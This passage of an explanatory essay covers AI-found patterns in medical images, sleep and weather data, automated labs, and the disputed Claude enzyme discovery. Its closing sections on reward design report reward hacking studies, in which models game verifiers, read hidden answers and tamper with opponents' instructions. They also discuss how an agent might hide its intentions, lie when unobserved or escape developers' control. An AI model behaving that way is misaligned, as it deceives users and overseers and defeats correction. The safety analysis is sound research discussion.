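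The evidence on retinas is strong because it has passed several of these tests. The sex predictions worked on photographs from a different source, and people could measure some of the signs in new patients. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) also matched men and women for age, ethnicity and severity of disease in their study of diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, so that the network could not use those differences to predict sex.

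### What later work explains about race

The race predictions were also accurate at other hospitals. In *Reading Race*, networks trained on one of the three main collections identified Black patients in the other two with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. But later work suggests that much of the cue comes from how staff and machines take X-rays, and hospitals may share those practices.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the cue is in the shades of grey rather than the shapes. They counted how many pixels have each brightness, ignoring where the pixels are. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that such counts alone are enough to identify race. Gichoya and colleagues had tried average brightness and found nothing, but an average is a much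 cruder measure. An image that is half black and half white has the same average as one that is grey all over, although their counts are completely different.

The direction from which staff take the X-ray is another major contributor, according to the same 2026 paper. Suppose staff X-ray emergency patients in bed, from the front, and other patients standing up, from behind. If patients from one racial group more often arrive as emergencies, a network could use the direction to guess a patient's race. Gichoya's team found that predictions remained good with data from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, but that would not rule out this explanation, because staff can use the same machine differently for different patients. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that correcting for such settings made models less likely to miss disease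 in underserved groups.

Other kinds of scan support the same explanation in part. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that networks analysing heart MRI scans relied mostly on fat under the skin and image artefacts, and experiments on scans with the heart removed supported this. Fat is part of the body, so not every cue comes from the machine. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at more than one institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate, carried over poorly between institutions, and seemed to depend on known differences between the groups.

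*RadDiff* (2026), which uses software to describe in words how sets of X-rays differ, concludes that "non-biological confounders" largely drive predictions of race. This is probably right for chest X-rays, though nobody has shown that the known cues account for the whole effect. The networks found something that radiologists had missed, but it seems to have more to do with how hospitals take X-rays than with human anatomy.

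A model that can identify race does not necessarily use it for diagnosis. Gichoya's team found that a network trained only to detect disease contained enough information to identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, and they warned that a radiologist would not notice if the network misused that information. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, however, found about as much information about race in networks trained to diagnose one disease as in a network trained on ordinary photographs, which had no reason to learn about race. It concluded that the diagnostic networks used race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

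### What one night of sleep can predict

In a sleep clinic, sensors record a patient's brain waves, eye movements, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing overnight. Doctors often reduce these recordings to the average number of times an hour that breathing stops or becomes shallow. *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes* argues that this average captures only a small part of what the sensors record and is not much help in predicting a patient's future health.

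*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) describes SleepFM, a model trained on more than 585,000 hours of sleep recordings from about 65,000 people. The researchers divided each signal into five-second pieces of 640 readings. The model first learned to match different signals from the same stretch of sleep, such as heartbeat and breathing, without using any diagnoses. The researchers then used health records from Stanford to train it to predict later illnesses.

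The researchers tested SleepFM on 5,019 other patients and 1,041 conditions. Their main measure, the C-index, is the share of patient pairs in which the model correctly predicts who develops the condition first. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. SleepFM scored at least 0.75 for 130 conditions, including 0.85 for dementia, 0.81 for heart attack and 0.84 for death from any cause.

These scores look less remarkable next to those of a simple model that uses only age, sex, race and body-mass index, because many illnesses become more common with age. The simple model scored 0.79 for predicting death. The next table gives average AUCs for predicting illness within six years.

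| Type of illness | Age, sex, race and body-mass index | Sleep recording only | Sleep recording, age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Neurological | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mental | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Respiratory | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Cancers and other tumours | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The recordings helped most with neurological illness and least with tumours. SleepFM's AUC of 0.90 for prostate cancer, for example, is not strong evidence that sleep recordings contain signs of the cancer, because the model also received each patient's age and sex, and only men get prostate cancer. The version without age and sex could still have partly inferred them, since SleepFM can estimate age from a recording alone with an average error of 7.3 years and predict sex with an AUC of 0.86.

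Some of the predictions may have been of illnesses that patients already had. Thapa and colleagues counted an illness as new if its first diagnosis came more than seven days after the recording. A patient diagnosed two weeks after the recording probably already had the illness when it was made. Detecting it would still be useful, but that is different from predicting dementia years in advance.

After training on recordings from before 2020, the model also did well on patients from 2020 onwards, scoring 0.83 for both death and dementia. It reached an AUC of 0.82 for stroke in a separate study of adults aged 40 and over, but only after further training on 3,291 people from that study. A hospital that used the model without such training might get worse results. Most people in the main data had gone to a clinic because of a suspected sleep disorder or another medical problem, so the scores may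 not apply to healthy people wearing a wristband.

The heart trace was the most informative signal for diseases of the circulation, and a single channel may be enough for some predictions. An earlier model that used one heart trace from sleep recordings had an AUC of 0.82 for atrial fibrillation, a form of irregular heartbeat, compared with 0.81 for SleepFM, which used additional signals. For death from cardiovascular disease, SleepFM scored 0.88 and an earlier model 0.84, though the earlier figure covered only people with sleep apnoea over ten years.

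The recordings come from passive observation, so they do not establish that changing how someone sleeps would prevent an illness. Poor sleep might cause a disease, result from its early stages, or share a cause with it.

### Forecasting weather from instrument readings

Conventional weather forecasting has two main steps. Forecasters first combine readings from satellites, balloons, ships and weather stations with an earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. A supercomputer then uses the equations of physics to calculate how that state will change. Most AI weather models replace only the second step and still need the estimate from the first.

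*Aardvark weather* (2024) describes an AI system that replaces both main steps of conventional forecasting. One part estimates the current state of the atmosphere from instrument readings, another predicts how it will change, and a third produces local forecasts. A full forecast takes about one second on four graphics processors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the world's best forecasting systems, uses about 1,000 hours of computing on supercomputer nodes for the first two steps. The paper also reports that Aardvark outperformed operational physics-based systems on several tasks.

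But Aardvark still relied on physics during training. It learned largely from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre produces by combining old observations with a physics-based model. Once trained, Aardvark needs only observations, but it may have learned some of that model's errors. Its success therefore does not show that a network can learn to forecast the weather from observations alone.

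Weather forecasts are much easier to check than medical predictions. Instruments around the world show within days whether a forecast was right, so a model that relied on a shortcut would soon make visible mistakes. It can take six years to find out whether someone whose sleep was recorded develops dementia.

### Patterns that people can sometimes learn

All of these findings are patterns, not laws. A network that applies a pattern to one patient can reveal a particular fact about them, such as their sex or probable future illness, perhaps without their consent. The findings are not tacit skills, because nobody had these abilities before, although ophthalmologists who have learned the retinal signs may now recognize them without being able to say exactly how.

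The retinal signs were beyond human knowledge only in the weakest sense, that nobody knew about them. Doctors could always see the vessels and dark patches, and they learned what these meant once somebody pointed them out. In Schut's terms, part of the machine-only knowledge turned out to be teachable. The shades of grey in an X-ray are harder to read, because nobody can count thousands of pixels by eye, but anyone can understand the explanation.

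The patterns SleepFM uses remain much less clear. Thapa and colleagues can tell which signals and stages of sleep help predict which diseases, but not which features of a particular night led to a prediction. Doctors can check how often the predictions come true, but they cannot yet learn to make such predictions themselves.

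## What more can a system learn when it runs its own experiments?

SleepFM's predictions do not show whether poor sleep causes dementia. As with the radiator log, more recordings of the same kind might never settle the question, but an experiment could.

### Two explanations for the same records

Suppose wristbands record the sleep of 1,000 people, and researchers find out six years later who has memory problems.

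| | Memory problems | No memory problems |
|---|---|---|
| 400 restless sleepers | 240 | 160 |
| 600 calm sleepers | 120 | 480 |

Memory problems affect 60% of the restless sleepers and 20% of the calm ones. One explanation is that restless sleep damages memory and triples the risk.

Another explanation is that sleep has no effect on memory. In this case, half of the 1,000 people have an undetected brain disease. It makes 400 of them sleep restlessly, and it causes memory problems in 60% of both the restless and the calm sleepers who have it. The 500 healthy people all sleep calmly, and 12% of them develop memory problems for other reasons. This predicts 240 cases among restless sleepers (60% of 400) and 120 among calm sleepers (60% of 100 plus 12% of 500). Both explanations predict the same table, so data from a million more wristbands would not help decide between them.

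Now suppose the researchers recruit another 400 restless sleepers and pick 200 of them at random to use a device that makes them sleep calmly. If restless sleep damages memory, about 40 of those 200 will develop memory problems. If the hidden disease is responsible, about 120 will, the same as in the group without the device. Chance would rarely shift either count by more than 15, so one experiment is enough to distinguish the two explanations. A count of 80 would suggest that both are partly right.

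In Pearl's notation, the wristbands measure only P(memory problems | calm), which is 20% under both explanations. The experiment measures P(memory problems | do(calm)) for restless sleepers, which is 20% under one explanation and 60% under the other. Random selection matters because people who chose to use the device might already be healthier. The device must also do nothing except calm sleep, because a sleeping pill that itself harmed memory, for example, would make the result misleading.

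Experiments can also create conditions that no existing record contains, such as arrangements of spheres that never occurred in the dusty-plasma recordings.

### A-Lab and the importance of measurement

In an automated laboratory, software proposes experiments, robots run them, instruments measure the results, and the software updates its predictions before proposing more.

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, became the best-known example in 2023. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues gave it a list of 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Its software chose which powders to mix and how hot to heat them, partly by learning from published recipes. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and an instrument then measured how the product scattered X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. If a sample contained too little of the target compound,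 the software tried another recipe. The team reported 41 new compounds after 17 days.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They found that the software had often matched the X-ray data poorly. They argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. For example, a calculation might predict that two metals alternate in a crystal like the colours on a chessboard, but in a disordered sample the metals occupy those places at random.

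On this account, the robots worked, but the laboratory could not reliably identify what it had made. Such mistakes are worse in an automated loop than in a single experiment because the software uses each wrong result to choose what to do next.

### GPT-5 and the cost of making a protein

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory to make a protein cheaply without living cells. The ingredients are DNA that encodes the protein, the contents of broken-open bacteria (called lysate), and a mixture of salts, sugars and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the amount from its brightness.

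GPT-5 designed mixtures for plastic plates with 384 small wells. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots then filled the wells, usually left them at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round. Six rounds took six months and used 480 plates. Including other tests, the project used more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures.

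The best previous recipe cost $1,676 per litre of mixture and yielded 2.4 grams of protein per litre, which comes to $698 a gram. The cheapest recipe from the new project yielded 3.04 grams per litre and cost $422 a gram, or 40% less.

GPT-5 chose most of the chemicals and their amounts. People loaded the machines, wrote the robots' programs and bought extra chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested. After GPT-5 pointed out in its notes on the first round that identical mixtures gave very different yields, staff reformulated several solutions and reduced the typical variation to 17%.

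People also set the amounts of lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the previous recipe's cost. The robots gave every well the same amounts, which were smaller than in the previous recipe. Judging by the published costs, this reduction accounts for about $330 of the roughly $390 saved per litre. GPT-5's choices may still have been essential, since they helped keep the yield high with less of the expensive ingredients.

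The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, for which staff had improved the lysate and the DNA. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper describing the previous best recipe. Because these changes came together, no one can tell how much each contributed. However, GPT-5 had suggested several of the previous best recipe's important chemicals before it received the paper.

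Even in an automated laboratory, some comparisons are passive observation. In the last round, mixtures with the chemical spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures contained spermidine, and may have added it mostly to mixtures that were better for other reasons. A proper test would compare the same mixtures with and without spermidine. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but say that further experiments are needed.

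The record yield also came from tests that people ran by hand in tubes. In the robots' small wells, the same mixture yielded only 0.29 grams a litre, probably because it got less oxygen. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, they could detect nine of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the results cover only one protein and one production system, and that the work still needed experienced people.

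The project produced better recipes but did not discover a new law of biochemistry. Nobody had tried these exact mixtures before, though any biochemist can read the recipes and use them.

In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, people chose 15 target molecules and wrote the instructions. Claude models then designed proteins, with little further help, to bind to those targets. More than 20% of the designs worked, but the success rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Finding out which designs worked still required laboratory tests.

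### Who discovered the enzyme system?

A-Lab's critics could compare its products with published compounds. It is much harder to show that a finding was unknown to everybody, including people who had not published their work.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a finding in viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system with distinctive DNA repeats, is the basis of widely used gene-editing tools. Claude made the discovery by searching existing DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and did not run any experiments.

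About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 possible enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to twenty, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. An agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences beside one enzyme's gene. The Anthropic team (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that each repeat is about 200 DNA letters long and that the system also includes a partner gene. The team named the system ART.

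Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory work. They put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and found that the bacteria made small RNA molecules from them. Data another group published in 2022 showed similar molecules during a viral infection. But nobody has shown what the system does, or even that the enzyme is active. To find out, researchers could remove the repeats or the enzyme's gene from a virus and see what changes.

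Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had shared its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA from the same 2022 data more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a paper on the enzymes.

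Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team could not access them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that existing knowledge and human direction contributed more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

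Anthropic has fairly good evidence that nobody had published the whole system. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), a 2021 paper on a virus called MarsHill described the enzyme and proposed an associated RNA, but did not describe the repeats or the partner gene. If Mestre's account is right, though, the system was already part of *H*, Schut's term for what humans know, whether or not Claude ever learned from his drafts, even though no search of the published literature could have found it.

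It is unclear whether Claude found the system independently. Anthropic gave the relevant DNA to seven of its models, and the four most capable noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt. When the DNA was in separate files and the models had analysis tools, one model's success rate dropped to 32%, often because it never read a stretch long enough to contain two repeats. The test shows that a model can notice such repeats by reading DNA, so Claude did not need Mestre's drafts for that step, but the drafts may still have influenced which systems Claude considered interesting.

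Researchers could get better evidence by repeating the whole search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts. They could also hide invented repeats in unfamiliar DNA and see whether Claude finds them without being told what to look for.

In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes. Infobae reports that the team had used a model trained only on DNA. Several groups were evidently close to this kind of finding, which makes an independent discovery by Claude more plausible but less remarkable.

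### Are physical experiments a natural brake?

Even a very intelligent system has to wait for a chemical reaction to finish or an illness to develop. Some people therefore expect experiments to limit how fast AI can advance science. The time that a project takes is roughly

number of rounds × (planning time + waiting time).

If a round of experiments takes nine days to plan and one day to run, an AI that plans instantly makes the work ten times as fast. The sleep experiment might take two months to plan but six years to run, so instant planning would save less than 3% of the time.

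The reactions took only five days of the six-month Ginkgo project, in six rounds of 20 hours. Much of the rest presumably went on preparing materials, sharing machines and improving the process. Better robots and more equipment could reduce the time spent on all of these. Running the mixtures in parallel saved far more time than that could, because almost 30,000 reactions of 20 hours each would have taken about 67 years one after another. Small wells also kept the total volume to about three litres, for almost 150,000 measurements of 20 microlitres each.

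Choosing experiments well can reduce the number of tests but may require more rounds of testing. Suppose a recipe could contain any of 1,000 amounts of sugar, exactly one amount gives the highest yield, and the yield falls steadily on either side of it.

| Method | Tests | Rounds | Waiting time at 20 hours a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every amount at once | 1,000 | 1 | 20 hours |
| Test 32 amounts spread evenly, then those around the best | about 92 | 2 | 40 hours |
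| Test one at a time, using each result to choose the next | 15 | 15 | 12.5 days |

A laboratory with plenty of robots can therefore finish sooner by running extra tests, but only when there are few possibilities. Twenty ingredients with ten possible amounts each give 10²⁰ mixtures, so even 36,000 tests cover almost none of them. The system needs some knowledge of chemistry, either beforehand or from earlier rounds, to choose promising mixtures.

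Simulation could replace some experiments, but titotal, the physicist who disputed the falling-apple claim, argued in another 2023 post that it has severe limits. The equation that governs electrons in a material is known, but it can be solved exactly only for the smallest systems. Table salt has 28 electrons for each pair of atoms, and each electron has three coordinates, for a total of 84. Even with only ten possible values for each coordinate, describing the electrons' joint state takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

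Physicists therefore use approximations. titotal gives the example of calculating the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which affects things like the colour of an LED. The computing time of one fast method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and that of a more accurate method grows with the fourth power. If the fast method takes a minute for 100 electrons, it takes about 17 hours for 1,000, while the more accurate method takes almost two years. Even the more accurate method was wrong by 11% for zinc oxide in results from 2006.

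Better algorithms may reduce these errors, but they cannot supply facts that nobody has measured. For example, a perfect calculation for pure silicon would not reveal which impurities a real piece contains. titotal concludes that an AI pursuing an ambitious plan would often need experiments, which would take time and give people more chances to notice it.

This is a good argument against replacing laboratories entirely, but a simulation does not have to be exact to be useful. As titotal describes, researchers use a rough simulation that takes little compute to discard most candidate materials, then more accurate ones to narrow down the rest, so they only have to make a few. If each of two stages eliminates 90%, a list of 10,000 materials shrinks to 100. AI can also learn fast approximations, as Aardvark did for weather.

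Robots may be an obstacle that is harder to overcome in the near term. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London, quoted in the article on Scripps News, thinks robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. The Ginkgo project avoided much of this problem by repeating one standard procedure thousands of times.

The need for experiments therefore slows research only a little when reactions are quick, samples are small and measurements are clear, and it does not slow the proving of theorems at all. It slows research much more when the outcome takes years to appear. Researchers testing a treatment for dementia might save time by measuring an early sign in the blood instead of waiting for memory problems. But they would first need evidence that changing the sign also changes the disease, and getting that evidence would probably require at least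 one long trial.

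## Is an AI safer when its goals are tied to sensor readings?

The Ginkgo project gave GPT-5 the goal of making protein more cheaply, which instruments could measure. Silver and Sutton want agents to pursue much broader goals, such as improving a user's fitness or reducing carbon dioxide in the air, with measurements to track progress. They expect this to make AI safer in some ways, but critics say such agents could improve the readings in ways that harm people.

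### A reward that changes with the user's feedback

No one sensor measures fitness, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a separate neural network could calculate the reward as a single number, using the agent's exchanges with the user and readings from the environment. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, but use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

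The user could also report how satisfied they are, and training would use those reports to adjust how the network chooses and combines the readings. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent learns to increase the measured reward, while at the upper level the system changes the reward to make the user more satisfied. Occasional reports from the user could therefore steer an agent that learns from thousands of readings a day.

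Suppose, for illustration, that the network starts with this formula:

score = steps/1,000 + 2 × hours of sleep − resting heart rate/5

The formula subtracts heart rate because fitter people usually have a lower resting heart rate. The table shows the daily score for four ways of living, first under this formula and then after two corrections.

| Plan | Steps, sleep, heart rate | Original score | No credit beyond 8,000 steps | Also no credit beyond 8 hours' sleep |
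|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present habits | 5,000; 7 hours; 70 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Daily walk, regular bedtime | 8,000; 7.5 hours; 65 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Long walks on an injured knee | 20,000; 7 hours; 65 | 21 | 9 | 9 |
| Sleeping pills every night | 3,000; 11 hours; 70 | 11 | 11 | 5 |

Under the original formula, the agent would score highest by urging the user to take long walks, which would raise the score from 5 to 21 but damage the knee. None of the three readings measures pain. After the user complains, the network no longer raises the score for extra steps, and sleeping pills become the highest-scoring plan, although they leave the user drowsy and inactive. The sensible plan scores highest only after a second complaint leads to the limit on sleep.

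### Why Silver and Sutton expect some gains in safety

The example illustrates one of Silver and Sutton's main arguments, that people can correct a wrong reward gradually. They apply it to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. In their view, signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened. People already adjust the goals they set for one another. For example, if a manager pays staff a bonus for each phone call they complete and finds that they are hanging up on customers, the manager will change the bonus. Silver and Sutton admit that this gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment", meaning that the AI's goals may still differ from what people want.

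"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also argues that an agent that keeps learning can respond to change. A fixed system might keep recommending a gym that a pandemic had closed, or keep relying on a broken heart monitor, whereas a learning agent could detect both problems. It could also notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it. David Silver, who wrote the paper with Richard Sutton, made the same point on a podcast, but added that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research. The paper also argues that AI progress would be naturally limited by the time physical experiments take.

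Silver and Sutton concede that people may have fewer chances to intervene and that the systems may be harder to interpret. Both problems would make correction harder. In the fitness example, the user felt the pain and knew the agent had recommended the walks. If the agent had instead made hundreds of small changes to the user's meals, bedtime and room temperature, for reasons nobody could understand, the user might have felt worse without knowing what to complain about.

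### Why correction might stop working

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give such agents safe goals, replied in April 2025 in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but argues that nobody, himself included, knows how to write a reward that would make it care about people.

One of Byrnes's concerns is specification gaming, in which a program earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. In a boat-racing game, for example, a program collected points by driving its burning boat in circles instead of following the course. Byrnes imagines a far more capable fitness agent that forces its user to exercise without end or straps the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent with the goal of teaching someone Spanish might bribe the examiner. If the user's feedback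 also counts towards the reward, an agent could earn more by pressuring the user to give good feedback.

Byrnes also worries about goals that generalise wrongly. The kind of agent he discusses receives its reward only after acting, so it plans using a learned estimate of future reward. That estimate may be wrong in situations unlike any the agent has encountered. His clearest example is that many people avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would feel good. Some alcoholics deliberately change their own future rewards by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This may be wise for a person, but an AI that changed its own reward would be much harder for its developers to predict. Training can correct a wrong estimate after the agent has acted on it, but that is too late if the action is irreversible, such as copying itself to a computer outside its developers'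 control.

Developers usually handle both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while and to produce profitable systems. But a good planner prepares for obstacles. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed, for example, packs a lunch. An agent that can foresee its developers switching it off or changing its goals can plan for that too, perhaps by hiding its intentions until nobody can stop it. In the fitness example, the corrections worked because the agent did nothing to prevent the complaints.

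Byrnes doubts that bi-level optimisation would help. He imagines a reward made from 100 measurements,

*r* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*s*₁₀₀,

where each *s* is a reading and the user's feedback sets each weight *w*. If every choice of weights would lead a very capable agent to do something terrible, a clever method of choosing the weights cannot make it safe. This objection is somewhat too quick, because a neural network can do more than set weights. In the fitness example, the limit on steps removed the reward for endless exercise. However, a paint shaker can produce 8,000 steps as easily as 20,000, so limits do not close the gap between a reading and what it is supposed to measure.

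Byrnes argues that a model trained to imitate human text picks up people's ordinary decency along with their other habits, while an agent that watches people and learns from rewards does not automatically copy them. If such an agent sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing is one way to get ice cream, but not that pushing in is wrong. On this view, replacing human data with measurements would remove a source of good behaviour as well as the mistakes of human raters.

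In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes extends the argument. He argues that a reward based only on visible behaviour cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a lie that goes unnoticed and loses 10 for one that is detected. If the chance of detection is *p*, the average gain from lying is (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers that threshold to about 1%, but the agent still benefits from learning which lies are unlikely to be detected. More sensors would catch more lies without changing that incentive.

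Byrnes thinks human social instincts work differently, because some of their rewards depend on thoughts. A person may feel pleased an hour after a conversation, when they realize that a puzzling remark was a compliment. He is studying whether an AI's reward could also depend on what happens inside the AI, but he has no finished design.

### What Byrnes's critics object

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that specification gaming would limit an AI's abilities as well as its safety. In the commenter's example, if training kept rewarding scientific papers that looked good but were wrong, AI research would stall until somebody fixed the problem, and the fix might also make AI safer. Byrnes replied that companies could get useful work without a general fix by waiting to see results. For instance, someone could give an agent $100,000 and reward it only after withdrawing $1 billion from the same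 account and spending a year checking for wrongdoing. He thinks this would work until the agent could seize control of the reward. The commenter answered that such an open-ended task would have so many loopholes that developers would need to solve much of the safety problem first.

Byrnes agrees that waiting for results would not work for research on AI safety itself, because an agent could earn its reward by convincing people of a wrong answer. The commenter thinks checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts partly support both views, because a computer could check the Lean proofs but people struggled to check the rest.

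Another commenter suggested that an AI would form its values early in training, when it was still too weak to force anyone to approve of it. Byrnes compared this to claiming that AlphaZero could never learn to sacrifice its queen because it had first learned that losing the queen is bad. A capable learner keeps finding new ways to earn reward, as people did when they invented ice cream and video games.

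The same commenter thought that Byrnes paid too little attention to goals that generalise wrongly. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning usually corrects such errors, because acting on them produces new evidence. The exceptions are irreversible actions and cases where the agent avoids situations that would correct it. Byrnes thereby concedes part of Silver and Sutton's case, since they also rely on continued learning.

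A more modest defence of Silver is that developers will have time to improve the design before AI systems can do irreparable damage. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, partly because some very capable people are also kind, but says nobody can be sure until someone finds it. The main disagreement is therefore about whether developers can find a lasting solution before agents can anticipate and evade correction.

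### How often models game measurable rewards

Software experiments provide evidence on part of this dispute. Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier checks each answer and rewards those that pass. Like a sensor, the verifier measures a result without relying on anyone's opinion of it.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east, but some models just listed the eastbound trains by name. A simple verifier accepts such a list because it gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, although the list is useless for any other train. To detect this shortcut, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answers again, because a real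 rule still works after the names change and a list does not.

The researchers found none of these shortcuts in models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, but found them repeatedly in GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models. GPT-5-mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, the models used 40 shortcuts on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest. The models sometimes disguised the list as a general rule, which would make the shortcut harder for a person to notice.

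Because these models differ in many ways, the comparison does not prove that RLVR was responsible. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model, using the simple verifier for one and the renaming test for the other. The first copy began to use shortcuts partway through training and relied on them more and more, while the second hardly used them. This is encouraging for Silver and Sutton, because a better reward prevented the problem. But the researchers already knew which shortcut to look for, and they tested only one kind of puzzle.

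*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a deliberately weak verifier. A model has to replace six digits with six pairs of digits, but the verifier checks only the last pair, so an answer with only that pair correct can earn the same reward as a fully correct one. The researchers cannot tell from the rewards alone whether the model is learning the task, so they also record whether the whole answer is correct.

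*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts of how much harm an imperfect verifier does. In the first, models still train well with verifier error rates of up to 20%, and any gaming of the verifier comes from their earlier training. In the second, reinforcement learning makes gaming worse.

The disagreement probably comes partly from the kind of error a verifier makes. If it gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, a correct answer is still rewarded four times as often as a wrong one. But if it always accepts one kind of wrong answer, those answers get the same reward as correct ones, and training will favour whichever is easier to produce.

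Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how often existing models game their tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, they added loopholes to 21 text-based games and automatically recorded whenever a model used one. Each of the 12 models had five runs of three games in each environment. The table shows the share of runs in which a model used the loophole at least once.

| Loophole | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
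|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a hidden answer | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Exploiting a bug in the game | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Interfering with the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

The average rate of use across the four loopholes was 17.2%. Models generally used loopholes more often in harder games, and an explicit ban reduced this without eliminating it. In one game, models that kept their memory from round to round almost always used a loophole again once they had used it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference.

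These rates depend on what the researchers counted as gaming, which included opening the hidden answer even if the model did not use it. The researchers also tested finished models whose training they did not control, so the tests show how the models behaved but not why.

In his 2025 exchange with the commenter, Byrnes expected companies to fix the dishonesty of models such as OpenAI's o3 soon, without new ideas. In these tests, the average rate of gaming rose from 16.0% for o3 to 23.3% for the later GPT-5-Codex, then fell to 8.5% for the still later GPT-5.4. All 12 models gamed at least some of the time.

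One remedy is to combine the verifier with a judge that assesses whether an answer does what the user wanted. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), developers have done this with models trained on human preferences and with language models that check the user's intent. Both require an extra model during training, which takes more memory and computing time. The judge may also undervalue a good answer, just as the expert undervalued pruning apple trees in July, which is the problem Silver and Sutton hoped to avoid.

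### From software checks to physical sensors

These experiments used text and programs, not wristbands or robots, so their rates don't show how often a fitness agent would game its sensors. A fitness agent may find fewer loopholes, because it gets only one sleep record per user each night, while a program can try thousands of answers in a short time and find a rare loophole by chance. But the agent's sensors may be easier to game, because no wristband measures everything that matters about a person's health, while a puzzle can have a nearly perfect verifier.

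The incentive is the same, however. Random errors in a step counter largely average out over several months, but if the counter always mistakes arm movements for steps, an agent can exploit that every day. An agent can also cause harm when the sensor works correctly. In the fitness example, the agent found two ways to harm the user even though every reading was accurate.

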